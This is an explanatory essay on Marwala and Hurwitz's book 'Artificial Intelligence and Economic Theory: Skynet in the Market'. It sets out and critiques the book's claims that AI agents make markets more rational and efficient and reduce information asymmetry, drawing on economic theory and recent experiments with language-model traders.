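# Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory: Skynet in the Market, by Tshilidzi Marwala and Evan Hurwitz

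## What is the book, and who has taken it up?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory: Skynet in the Market* is a 2017 book by Tshilidzi Marwala and Evan Hurwitz, two South African engineers who work on artificial intelligence (AI). It is about how economics changes when computer programs do the buying, selling and trading that people used to do. Marwala and Hurwitz go through the standard theories, from supply and demand to portfolio choice, and argue that they need updating because they describe human decision makers. Above all, they expect AI agents (programs that gather information and make economic decisions in place of a person) to make markets more rational and efficient. The subtitle refers to Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

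Springer released the e-book on September 18, 2017, and the hardback a week later. The book has 204 pages, 15 chapters and technical appendices, and it belongs to the computer science series Advanced Information and Knowledge Processing.

### Authors and origins

Marwala earned a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000 with a thesis on using neural networks to identify faults from vibration data. He was deputy vice-chancellor for research at the University of Johannesburg from 2013 to 2017, became its vice-chancellor in January 2018, and has been Rector of the United Nations University since March 2023. Hurwitz studied electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand and finished a PhD at the University of Johannesburg in 2014 under Marwala's supervision. The two were already working together in 2007, when they wrote up a program that learned to bluff at cards, and *New Scientist* covered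 it.

The book grew out of short papers that its authors first posted online. In *Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory* (October 2015), Marwala and Hurwitz argued that two AI agents would differ less in what they know than two people do, and would therefore trade less. The paper is a few pages long and contains no model or simulation. Marwala's *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* followed in March 2017. The book's chapter on rational choice repeats that paper's abstract almost word for word and adds a claim about forecast errors.

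The best open text on the book's overall plan is another preprint from March 2017, Marwala and Hurwitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories* (2017). It is evidently a draft of the book's introduction, since its section numbers start at 1.1, the authors call it a paper in some places, a book in others and once a thesis, and they cite the Springer volume as accepted.

In that draft they take their central question from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who held that human rationality has limits. They ask, "Is the rationality of machines bound?" and whether the bounds are wider or narrower than a person's. They set this question within a history in which every industrial revolution brought its own economics. Steam came with Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Marx, electricity with mass production and Keynes, and the transistor with the theory of efficient markets. They consider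 AI the fourth revolution and argue that it should bring new theory too.

The history is loose. The draft dates the first industrial revolution to 1874, about a century late, and three past cases do not show that a fourth must follow. But the argument does not really depend on this history. A theory of choice makes assumptions about the chooser, and it is worth asking which of them are false of people but could be true, or less false, of machines.

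The book is organised by economic theory. *Introduction to man and machines* (2017) covers Marx, the invisible hand, comparative advantage and the AI methods in 14 pages. *Rational choice and rational expectations* (2017) begins on page 27, *Information asymmetry* (2017) is chapter 6, *Pricing* (2017) is chapter 8, and *Efficient market hypothesis* (2017) begins on page 101. The book also covers bounded rationality, behavioural economics, game theory, portfolio theory, causality and mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a market so that self-interested players reach a result the designer wants.

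Marwala and Hurwitz also add two ideas, rational counterfactuals and rational opportunity costs. Suppose a farmer planted wheat. His opportunity cost is the return he would have had from the best alternative, say maize, and nobody ever observes that return. They propose to estimate it by using an AI model that links choices to outcomes, then searching for the choice that would have given the outcome the farmer wanted. The estimate can only be as good as how well the model represents cause and effect. A model based only on the fact that maize growers tend to be richer would give this farmer bad advice.

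### The theories in question

Four ideas come up again and again in the book, and three of them have everyday-sounding names with narrower technical meanings.

In the textbook theory of rational choice, a person considers every option and picks the one with the highest utility, a number for how much the person values the outcome. Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, pointed out that people have limited information, time and mental capacity, so they settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, a farmer choosing a fertiliser does not compare every product in every possible kind of weather. Marwala extends Simon's idea with "flexibly bounded rationality", the claim that better data and more computing power widen these limits without removing them.

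Rational expectations are forecasts that use all available information and are not systematically wrong, given how the economy works. Adaptive expectations, by contrast, use only past values of whatever is being forecast. If the price of maize rises by a dollar every year and a farmer always expects last year's price, the forecast is a dollar too low every year. A farmer with rational expectations would notice the trend. That farmer could still be wrong, even badly wrong, after an unforeseeable drought, as long as the errors were not consistently too high or too low. Rational expectations are therefore not necessarily accurate, but Marwala and Hurwitz tend to confuse rationality with accuracy. In the draft, they write that text and picture data make "the predictions of rational expectations more accurate".

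The efficient market hypothesis, which goes back to the economist Eugene Fama, holds that asset prices reflect all available information, so no one can consistently beat the market without taking more risk. Suppose a publicly traded farming company announces a record harvest. Its share price jumps within moments, and someone who reads the news the next morning is too late to profit from it. Economists distinguish versions of the hypothesis by what "all available information" covers: past prices only, everything public, or private knowledge as well. In every version, "efficient" describes how prices relate to information, so an efficient market can still be unfair or expensive to use.

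Information asymmetry occurs when one party to a transaction knows more than the other. George Akerlof's classic example is the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them off the market. The average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less. The two standard remedies are signalling and screening. In signalling, the informed party does something hard to fake, such as earning a difficult degree before applying for a job. In screening, the uninformed party gets the other to reveal what it knows. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy with a high excess, which careful drivers will choose and reckless ones will avoid. Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared a Nobel Prize for work on these problems.

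### What the authors mean by AI

Marwala and Hurwitz treat AI as a family of computing techniques that imitate something in nature, such as the brain, evolution or a flock of birds. They set out the technical details in six appendices. Five cover AI methods: the multi-layer perceptron (a basic type of neural network), particle swarm optimisation, simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic. The sixth covers Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one series of numbers helps predict another.

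A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce a prediction. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the predictions fit past data. One example in the draft uses parents' income to predict whether their children will go to college. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms instead search for the best answer to a problem already stated as a formula. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate answers, drops the worst, recombines the rest, changes a few at random and repeats. In a particle swarm, the candidates move like a flock of birds, each steering partly towards the best spot it has found and partly towards the best spot any of them has found. Marwala and Hurwitz compare the flock to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it has order without a leader.

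They also rely on multi-agent simulation, in which many small programs with different aims and rules trade with one another while the researcher watches what prices emerge.

AI plays two roles in the book, and Marwala and Hurwitz do not always keep them apart. It is sometimes a tool for economists and investors, as when a genetic algorithm rebalances a portfolio or a simulation replaces an unwieldy equation, and sometimes a market participant itself. Only the second role bears on what happens to theories about people when machines make the decisions. Better software for choosing a portfolio leaves Harry Markowitz's theory of trading off risk against return largely unchanged, and Marwala and Hurwitz themselves write that their rebalancing method stays within its framework. The theories that might have to change are those in the chapters on rational choice, information asymmetry, pricing and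 market efficiency.

The agents now on sale work differently. *Agentic markets*, a 2026 article on agents built with generative AI, describes systems that take a loosely worded goal in ordinary language, infer what the user probably wants, sort through many alternatives and make the purchase. Its examples include shopping through ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise. It contrasts these agents with earlier rule-based systems and with "optimizing over fully specified utility functions", which fairly describes what a genetic algorithm does.

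The difference affects how far the book's arguments apply to language-model agents. A particle swarm optimizes a formula that a person wrote down, so it has no instructions to misinterpret, though the person may have written the wrong formula. A language-model agent told to book "a nice trip, not too expensive" can misinterpret the request and buy the wrong thing. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies language models in markets for expert services, where the customer cannot judge whether the expert provided the right treatment or charged for work never done. The paper treats how well such agents coordinate in these markets as an open question, whereas Marwala and Hurwitz mostly assumed that the machine was competent.

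Marwala and Hurwitz did anticipate some of what was coming. The draft has a passage on "generalized intelligence", illustrated by a Korean robot that drives a car and drills holes, and they expected trading programs to draw on Twitter and web searches as well as prices. But they did not have a machine that takes instructions in plain English and acts on them.

### Reception

No scholarly journal appears to have reviewed the book. The best available measures of its academic use are the Scopus citation counts for individual chapters, shown on the University of Johannesburg's research portal. Scopus is a large index of academic literature. In spring 2026, more than eight years after publication, the most cited of the four chapters below had six citations.

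| Chapter | Citations in Scopus | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient market hypothesis* | 6 | May 2, 2026 |
| *Introduction to man and machines* | 5 | May 1, 2026 |
| *Rational choice and rational expectations* | 1 | April 30, 2026 |
| *Information asymmetry* | 1 | May 25, 2026 |

These numbers are small, and they may overstate outside interest. The portal gives one total per chapter, without separating out citations by Marwala and his collaborators, and a work that cites two chapters counts twice. Marwala often cites his own work. He wrote or co-wrote eight of the 15 references in the 2015 preprint, and 13 of the 14 short sections on economic theories in the draft introduction refer the reader to the forthcoming book, usually as the only source. The numbers could also be too low, because Scopus does not cover everything and citations to the whole book may not appear under its chapters.

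Work by other authors that builds on the book is hard to find. The clearest outside use is of the 2015 preprint, which Gudbrand Tandberg cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory*, a student paper for a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. Tandberg wrote that the preprint had found "in simulations" that markets of artificial agents have less information asymmetry and are more efficient. Marwala and Hurwitz ran no simulations for the preprint and only surmised this. They do report simulated results in the abstract of the book's corresponding chapter, so Tandberg's description fits the chapter better than the preprint.

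Tandberg's survey also shows that Springer is partly wrong to advertise the impact of AI on economic theories as "a subject that has not been studied". Tandberg traces the meeting of the two fields back to the early 1990s, and the literature he lists includes a 1994 paper by N. J. Vriend called "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory", the same main title as the book. Those early papers mostly use artificial agents to model people, which is the first of AI's two roles, so the claim to be first is wrong for that half of the book. It is more defensible for the half about machines as market participants in their own right, though the draft's wording, that the subject had not been "extensively studied", is safer.

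### The later books

Marwala has continued the project, both alone and with other collaborators. In 2020 he and Tankiso Moloi published *Artificial Intelligence in Economics and Finance Theories* in the same Springer series. It is shorter, at 125 pages, and treats a new set of theories in the same way. According to the opening chapter, *Introduction to artificial intelligence in economics and finance theories* (2020), these include Solow's theory of economic growth, the Phillips curve (which relates inflation to unemployment) and the Laffer curve (which relates tax rates to tax revenue). They also include adverse selection and moral hazard, which are consequences of information asymmetry, so on these topics the 2020 book continues directly from chapter 6 of the earlier one. The opening chapter had 11 Scopus citations in March 2026, more than any of the four 2017 chapters in the table.

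Marwala returned to the limits of machine rationality in a 2021 book, *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* (Elsevier). He starts with European data protection law, which he reads as requiring that machine decisions be explainable, and argues that the explanations must also be rational. He then asks whether anyone can measure a machine's rationality, and whether a population of machines decides more rationally than a single one. The second question matters a good deal for markets, but the 2017 book largely passed over it by moving straight from rational agents to a rational marketplace. Marwala keeps the older conclusion that "optimally designed machines are more rational than human beings". The 2021 book had eight Scopus citations in April 2026.

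By June 2026, Marwala's emphasis had changed. In *The Market Can No Longer Govern Itself*, written for the United Nations University, he returned to the efficient market hypothesis without mentioning the 2017 book. He attributed the main inefficiencies of modern markets to opaque systems and firms' reliance on similar models, rather than to the biases of human traders.

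## Would AI decision makers make markets more rational and efficient?

Marwala and Hurwitz answer yes, and their case has five steps:

1. An AI agent can combine more kinds of data than a person can, including prices, text, pictures and web searches.
2. Its forecasts therefore have less bias (error in a consistent direction) and less variance (scatter).
3. It can search through far more options.
4. It decides consistently, whereas people change their minds for irrelevant reasons.
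5. Its choices are therefore closer to those of the textbook rational chooser, and a market with more such agents is more efficient.

Step 2 comes from the abstract of the chapter *Rational choice and rational expectations*. The claim about efficiency comes from the abstract of *Efficient market hypothesis*, which uses the verb "surmises". Most of the problems arise in moving from the single decision maker in steps 1 to 4 to the market in step 5.

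A smaller problem is that a decision maker can be consistent but inaccurate, like a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy. Another is that a search can only find the best option according to the goal it is given. In his 2017 preprint on rational choice, Marwala uses the example of flying from Johannesburg to New York. The direct flight takes 18 hours, and the trip takes 24 via London, 26 via Paris and 36 via Dubai. He defines utility as one divided by the number of hours, so the direct flight has the highest utility. With thousands of routes, a traveller would need software to compare them all. But a traveller who also cares about the fare might prefer London, and software using this formula would still choose the direct flight because the formula leaves out the fare.

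The preprint also defines "rational opportunity cost" as a forgone option with the same expected utility as the chosen one. The opportunity cost of flying direct would ordinarily be the next best trip, via London, but in Marwala's sense there is none, because no other route has the same expected utility. When two routes do tie, his concept shows only that the traveller could have taken either. The ordinary concept is more useful because it shows how much is at stake in the choice.

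### How far the bounds can stretch

Marwala (2013), in *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, proposed a remedy for each of the limits that Simon described. Signal processing reduces measurement errors. Where data are missing, a neural network learns how the variables are related, and a genetic algorithm searches for the values that best fit those relationships. A machine replaces the human brain, whose decisions can depend on hunger or anger. However, if a company hides a debt that affects nothing else in its accounts, no method can recover the missing figure.

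In the 2013 paper, Marwala also argued that rationality has no degrees and "is either there or absent." He considers Masindi, a young man with a heart problem who consults both a cardiologist and an astrologer, to be irrational rather than half rational. But in the 2017 draft of the later book, Marwala and Hurwitz write that wider bounds increase "the degree of rationality", and their case depends on machines being more rational than people without being perfectly rational. The later view is better because an agent that compares a thousand routes and one that compares three may both fall short of the ideal, and it is useful to be able to say which falls further short.

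Marwala again reasons in terms of degree when he predicts what whole economies will be like. In the 2017 preprint, he expects an economy of human decision makers to follow behavioural economics, which studies people's systematic departures from rational choice. An economy of rational machines would "probably" be neoclassical, fitting the standard theory of agents who maximise utility. If half the decision makers were human and half were machines, he expects the economy to be "half neoclassical and half behavioral".

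That last prediction is doubtful, because markets do not simply average the behaviour of their participants. Suppose a share is worth 100 dollars and human enthusiasm has pushed it to 120. Machines that correctly value the share, and can borrow enough shares to sell, will drive the price back towards 100 even if most traders are human. If they cannot borrow shares, the price may stay at 120. A machine that predicts the enthusiasm will last another week may even buy at 120 to sell at 140, which makes the bubble bigger. Marwala's preprint opens with a similar point, that a rational decision allows for other people's irrationality. Its example is a doctor who prescribes medicine to a superstitious patient and also arranges for someone to supervise.

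Prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. An investor may therefore keep a falling share to avoid admitting the loss. Marwala (2015) discussed the theory alongside bounded rationality and efficient markets in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory*. Marwala and Hurwitz surmise that it applies less as the level of AI decision makers in use rises. Their view is reasonable for a genetic algorithm, which is averse to losses only if someone writes that into its goal. It is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing.

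### The conflict study

Marwala's preprint uses data from international disputes rather than markets, on the grounds that conflict is a major source of economic instability. It applies the method that he and Hurwitz propose for estimating opportunity costs, in which an optimiser searches for inputs to a trained network that give the desired outcome.

The study comes from *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey, 2007), which used data on pairs of states from 1946 to 1992 to predict whether a pair would begin a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force short of war. The network had seven inputs. The study treated three as fixed: distance between capitals, a shared border and whether either state was a major power. The other four were "controllable": alliance, democracy, trade dependency and capability, which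 is the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's. The optimiser adjusted these four, singly or together, until the network predicted peace.

Marwala reports results for 286 disputes. Changing only the alliance variable switched the prediction to peace in 77% of them. Changing only democracy did so in 90%, dependency in 98% and capability in 99%, while changing all four together did so in every case. (The 2007 paper gives 100% for both dependency and capability.) Marwala concludes that these conflicts "could have been avoided".

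The 286 disputes were only those the network recognised, out of 392 in the test data. It labelled the other 106 as peace and raised 6,851 false alarms. About 4% of its conflict predictions were correct, while about 0.5% of its peace predictions turned out to be disputes. That sevenfold difference is informative for such rare events, but it is a difference between pairs of states and does not show what would happen if someone changed a given pair.

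A network trained on past cases estimates how often allied states fight, or $P(\text{dispute} \mid \text{allied})$. But a policy maker needs to know how often two states would fight if someone made them allies, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $P(\text{dispute} \mid do(\text{allied}))$. Suppose states with a common enemy tend to form alliances and also tend not to fight each other. If the common enemy prevents the fighting, a treaty between two hostile states may have no effect. Causation can also run the other way, as when firms foresee a dispute and cut trade beforehand. Marwala and his colleagues used inputs from the year before each outcome, but that rules out neither possibility. Their study included no experiments, which Marwala and Hurwitz call the most reliable way to detect causality.

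An optimiser can make matters worse by finding inputs that no one could bring about. In *Rational Counterfactuals*, Marwala (2014) used the same kind of data to introduce rational counterfactuals, which are changes to the facts that would have led to a desired outcome. He finds them by minimising the squared gap between the model's output and the target. In his example, the model predicts war between two neighbouring states whose capitals are as close together as any in the data. The optimiser reaches peace partly by raising the alliance variable from 0.1 to 0.8, although in these data two states are either allies (1) or not (0). It also seems to move the capitals 70% of the way towards the greatest distance in the data, while keeping the states neighbours.

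Restricting the search to controllable inputs does not guarantee sensible advice either. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict*, Marwala and Lagazio (2007) recommended that policy makers promote peace by increasing capability, for example through military spending. But their capability variable is a ratio, which stays the same if both states arm at the same rate and falls if the weaker one arms. Marwala and colleagues were more careful in the paper with Tettey, where they warned against applying the model "blindly".

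### Can a trained network have rational expectations?

Marwala suggests the same procedure for monetary policy, predicting inflation from interest rates and other variables, then searching for the interest rate that gives the desired inflation. The people in this model also make forecasts, so the theory of rational expectations is relevant.

Under adaptive expectations, this year's forecast is last year's forecast plus a fraction λ of last year's error:

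$$P^e_t = P^e_{t-1} + \lambda\,(P_{t-1} - P^e_{t-1}), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

Here $P_t$ is the actual price in year $t$ and $P^e_t$ is the forecast. If λ is 1, the forecast is simply last year's price, as with the farmer who was always a dollar too low. A smaller λ does worse in that market: the forecast eventually settles at 1/λ dollars too low, which is two dollars for a λ of 0.5. Rational expectations instead use everything known at the end of last year, $I_{t-1}$:

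$$P^e_t = E[P_t \mid I_{t-1}]$$

Nothing in $I_{t-1}$ could then have predicted the errors.

Marwala calls a forecast adaptive if it uses only a variable's own past and rational if it includes other variables, and he writes that including them eliminates systematic errors. Adding variables often helps, but it doesn't guarantee this. John Muth, who proposed rational expectations in 1961, set a stricter test that required forecasts to match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. That theory has to account for the effects of the forecasts.

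In an invented maize market, farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the larger harvest then lowers the price, so that $P = 15 - 0.5P^e$, where $P$ is the price and $P^e$ is the price farmers expect. If they all expect 10 dollars, the price is 10, which makes 10 the rational expectation. But for years they have trusted an official guide that predicts 8 dollars, so the price has been 11 every year. A network trained on those years correctly predicts 11. When all the farmers switch to the network's forecast, they plant for a price of 11 and the price falls to 9.50, so the forecast that was unbiased while they followed the guide is now too high.

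Retraining can solve this. If the network always predicts the latest price, its next forecasts are 9.50, 10.25 and 9.88, which approach 10. So a machine that keeps learning may well arrive at Muth's rational expectations. But if farmers respond three times as strongly, so that $P = 25 - 1.5P^e$, the rational expectation is still 10, while the forecasts go from 11 to 8.50 to 12.25 and move further from 10 each year.

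In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related objection to using past data to choose policies. People's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a relationship that held under one policy may break down under another. A network trained on decades of cautious central banking is a poor guide to what firms and workers will do once they expect a different policy. Marwala and Hurwitz count it in AI's favour that it excludes "individual perception of the future", but forecasting an economy well includes predicting how other people perceive the future.

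### Errors that do not cancel out

Even if every machine forecasts better than every person, a market of machines may still do worse. A price roughly pools traders' estimates, so what counts is the error left after averaging. If $N$ traders make errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right)$$

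Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but does nothing to the second.

In a made-up example, 100 people make unbiased, independent errors with a variance of 9, so the variance of their average is 9/100, or 0.09. One hundred copies of a machine all make the same error, with a variance of 1, and averaging identical errors leaves the variance at 1. A typical error is 3 for one person and 1 for one machine, but 0.3 for the people's average and 1 for the machines' average. The market of machines is therefore less accurate than the market of people, even though each machine is more accurate than each person.

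People's errors are probably not independent, because people read the same news and copy one another. With these numbers, the machines do better once the correlation between people's errors exceeds about 0.1. The outcome therefore depends on how alike the members of each group are.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trades that was not a response to the gap between price and value. For a single model, this part had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, so about half of it was shared. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike the models were. More capable models were more alike, but this trend is tentative because the study tested only seven models, most of them small.

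### Two meanings of "efficient"

A market has allocative efficiency when goods go from the cheapest suppliers to the buyers who value them most. It has informational efficiency, the subject of Fama's hypothesis, when prices reflect the available information. The newspaper article *Are South African markets efficient* (Marwala, 2018) treats the two as the same.

In the article, Marwala also misjudges some of his evidence. The rand gained 30 cents when South Africa got a new finance minister, and he takes such movements as a sign of inefficiency. But a new minister is news about future policy, and in an informationally efficient market prices react to news at once. Steinhoff, whose market value fell from 104 billion rand in 2015 to 9 billion in 2018, is a better example of a wrong price. However, its managers had apparently withheld information from shareholders, and faster analysis of public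 data would not necessarily have exposed this information asymmetry.

Allocative efficiency may require very little rationality. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, and this rule was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%. Suppose a buyer values a bag of maize at 3 dollars and a seller can supply it for 1. Any price in between yields the same total gain of 2 dollars, so a random price in that range is as efficient as a carefully chosen one, though it is a poor guide to what maize is worth.

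*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* contains the objection that these programs are more rational than their name suggests, since their trades always improve their position. That is still a very low bar for rationality. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, added that some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence. So Marwala and Hurwitz's case is stronger for informational efficiency, where processing more data should matter.

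There it meets a different obstacle, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. Suppose it costs 100 dollars to research a company, and its share price already reflects everything the research would show. Nobody would pay for the research, so the price would stop reflecting it, and research would become profitable again. The market settles in between, where prices leave out just enough information for research to cover its cost. If AI cuts that cost to 10 dollars, more traders will do research and prices will become more informative, as Marwala and Hurwitz predict. But prices cannot become fully informative while information costs anything.

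### Experiments with language models

Economists have long used simple laboratory markets to study how people trade, and researchers have now run such experiments with language models. Some of the results support the book's argument. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding, in which investors follow the crowd. The models made more rational decisions than people, relying mainly on their private information rather than on market trends. This could mean fewer bubbles. However, Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd, which was optimal in their setting, by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. They also found that the models had inherited some human biases, so prospect theory may remain relevant to them.

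The evidence on bubbles is mixed. According to *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), Henning and colleagues found in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) that markets of language models often look "too rational" compared with human ones. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports 20-round simulated markets in which an asset's value stayed at 14, yet its price rose above 14 in the early rounds before falling. This happened whether the traders all used the same model or different ones.

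Ross and colleagues also ran a market, which produced evidence for and against the book's argument. Over 100 rounds, an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90. Language models received a noisy signal of this value and traded alongside programs that traded at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with no random traders, the average gap between the two was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. This supports step 5 of the book's argument, although the experiment compared language models with random traders, not with people.

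The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the signal was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. Each additional language model then made the price less accurate. With no random traders left, the average gap was five to seven times what random traders alone produced. The models may partly have been following the instruction rather than judging poorly. But real traders also read commentary that tells them what to do, and the models all made the same mistake at once.

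Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, compared LLMs directly with people by repeating economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a double auction for five rounds, each knowing only their own limit price. In theory, they should have made six trades per round at about 2 dollars. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each of three models, and the table gives the averages. Price dispersion measures how far prices strayed from 2 dollars, as a percentage of that price.

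| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved, lowest to highest round | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | not given | 11.8% | 3.5% |

In every round, people's prices were closer to 2 dollars than any model's. GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents held out for better deals, improving their offers by only a cent at a time, and many had not traded when the round ended. More time might have helped. Newer models may also do better, but greater capability was no advantage here, as the smallest of the three models came closest to the efficient result. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size, and they call for a separate study of it.

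## Would AI agents reduce information asymmetry and trading?

Marwala and Hurwitz predict that AI agents will reduce information asymmetry, and that this will lead to fewer trades. AI probably narrows some differences in knowledge, but that would reduce trading only where one side gains what the other loses, and much trade benefits both sides.

### From equal agents to fewer trades

In their 2015 preprint, Marwala and Hurwitz argue that AI makes signalling and screening easier. In hiring, for example, they write that social networks can signal information about an applicant more accurately than the applicant can. They add that an employer can build a profile from the internet instead of asking the applicant, and they expect the profile to be more accurate because people forget facts and do not reveal everything.

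The point about screening is reasonable, but making signalling "easier" is the wrong goal. A degree is a useful signal because less capable students find it harder to earn, whereas an AI system can write a polished application letter for anyone who asks.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, model an employer who receives an AI-generated estimate of each worker's ability, $s = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the true ability and $\varepsilon$ is random error. As the error shrinks, the employer can offer each worker a suitable contract, and workers profit less from what they know about themselves. The basic model assumes that workers cannot manipulate the estimate. Without this assumption, workers avoid faking the estimate only if doing so is costly enough or the penalties are high enough.

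Marwala and Hurwitz suppose that two AI agents with the same capabilities deal with each other and search the same online sources. Both find similar information, so neither has an advantage, and a market full of such agents is more efficient. But they think many trades happen because each side believes it is getting the better deal, and that differences in information create this belief. They expect the number of trades to be "greatly reduced" without these differences.

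Marwala and Hurwitz also mention a thought experiment in which someone ranks 20 paintings by value, then ranks them quite differently ten days later. A machine that always gave the same ranking would avoid some foolish purchases. But this example is about consistency rather than information asymmetry, since the person may have known the same things both times.

The preprint supports this claim only with verbal argument. In the simulation behind the book chapter *Information asymmetry*, trading volume fell as the number of AI agents grew. But the chapter's abstract does not describe the simulation and the full text is behind a paywall, so outsiders cannot check whether the result simply follows from an assumption in the design. If the simulated traders could profit only by knowing more than each other, giving them equal information would automatically stop them trading.

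### The $13 sale

Marwala and Hurwitz illustrate the argument with a seller who thinks a good is worth $10 and a buyer who thinks it is worth $15. The buyer and seller agree on $13, so the seller believes he has made $3 and the buyer believes he has made $2. Marwala and Hurwitz say this sale cannot happen if both know the good's true value. Whether they are right depends on why the valuations differ.

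Suppose the good is a sack of flour. The seller has more than he can use, and the buyer is a baker who has run out. Both valuations are correct, because the flour is worth $15 to the baker and $10 to the seller. If each learns everything about the other, the total gain from trading is still $15 − $10 = $5, so they still have reason to trade, though they may settle on a different price.

Now suppose the good is a share in a company that is about to pay out $12 per share and close. The share is worth $12 to anyone who holds it. At $13 the seller gains $1 and the buyer loses $1, so an informed buyer would refuse. Marwala and Hurwitz are right about this case, where the good has what they call a "true value", but they apply their conclusion to goods and services in general.

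For the flour, better information could even produce more trades. If the seller does not know how much the baker would pay, he may hold out for $16 and lose the sale. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both valuations are secret and neither side is sure that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. AI agents that could verify each other's valuations would avoid this problem, although a seller who knows what a customer would pay can also charge that much.

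### When asymmetry prevents trade

Marwala and Hurwitz cite Akerlof, but in his used-car model asymmetry stops trade. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality $q$ is worth $q$ thousand dollars to its owner and $1.5q$ thousand to a buyer, so every car should change hands, but only the owners know the quality of their cars.

At a price of $p$ thousand dollars (up to 2), the only owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth less than $p$ to them. The average quality on offer is therefore $p/2$, and the average car is worth this much to a buyer:

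$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p$$

At a price of $2,000, buyers expect a car worth $1,500. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best cars leave the market, and buyers expect a car worth $1,125. At any price, buyers expect a car worth only three quarters of what they would pay, so nobody buys.

If buyers could see the quality, every car would sell. A car of quality 1, for example, would sell for between $1,000 and $1,500. The cars would also sell if nobody knew their quality, including the owners, because the average car is worth $1,000 to owners and $1,500 to buyers. Trade fails here only because owners know more than buyers. An AI agent that could reliably inspect cars for buyers would take this market from no trade to full trade.

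Language models have already done something similar in a simulated market for information. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) let AI agents read passages from research papers before deciding whether to buy them. If an agent did not buy a passage, the marketplace erased it from the agent's memory, which a seller cannot do with a human customer.

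Agents that could read passages before buying chose the best one, and only that one, more often than agents that saw only titles. The increase was about 17 percentage points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. The share of agents that bought nothing fell by about 7 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so less asymmetry meant more trade with those models, but it rose by about 4 points for Llama 2. These models are old, and newer ones may judge passages better, but sellers would still have to trust the marketplace to make agents forget the passages they don't buy.

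### Private information is not enough

For goods with the same value to everyone, such as shares, the no-trade theorem undermines the claim that trade needs information asymmetry. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that once people have made all the trades that suit their needs, new private information gives them no reason to trade again. This holds if they are all rational, interpret evidence in the same way, and know this about each other.

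For example, suppose a share is worth either $10 or $14, with equal probability, and only its owner knows which. The owner offers it for $12. If it were worth $14, the owner would keep it, so the buyer can infer from the offer that it is worth $10, and declines. Every price between $10 and $14 fails for the same reason.

Speculation therefore requires something besides private information, such as overconfidence, or traders who read the same evidence differently and don't change their minds when they meet someone who disagrees. Marwala and Hurwitz could still be right that rational machines would speculate less, but the reason would be that each machine draws the right conclusion from the other's offer, even if the machines know different things.

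Current language models do not seem to behave this way. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading*, the models disagreed about the asset's prospects and traded more when they disagreed more. A one-unit rise in the standard deviation of their expectations was associated with about 217 more units traded. This supports the link Marwala and Hurwitz draw between differing views and trading, but it also shows that AI agents can hold many different views themselves.

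People also trade for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. A maize farmer who fears low prices and a miller who fears high ones can fix a price now for next season's crop. This hedging makes both safer even if their forecasts are identical. A family may sell shares because it needs cash for a house, and a pension fund may sell to pay its pensioners.

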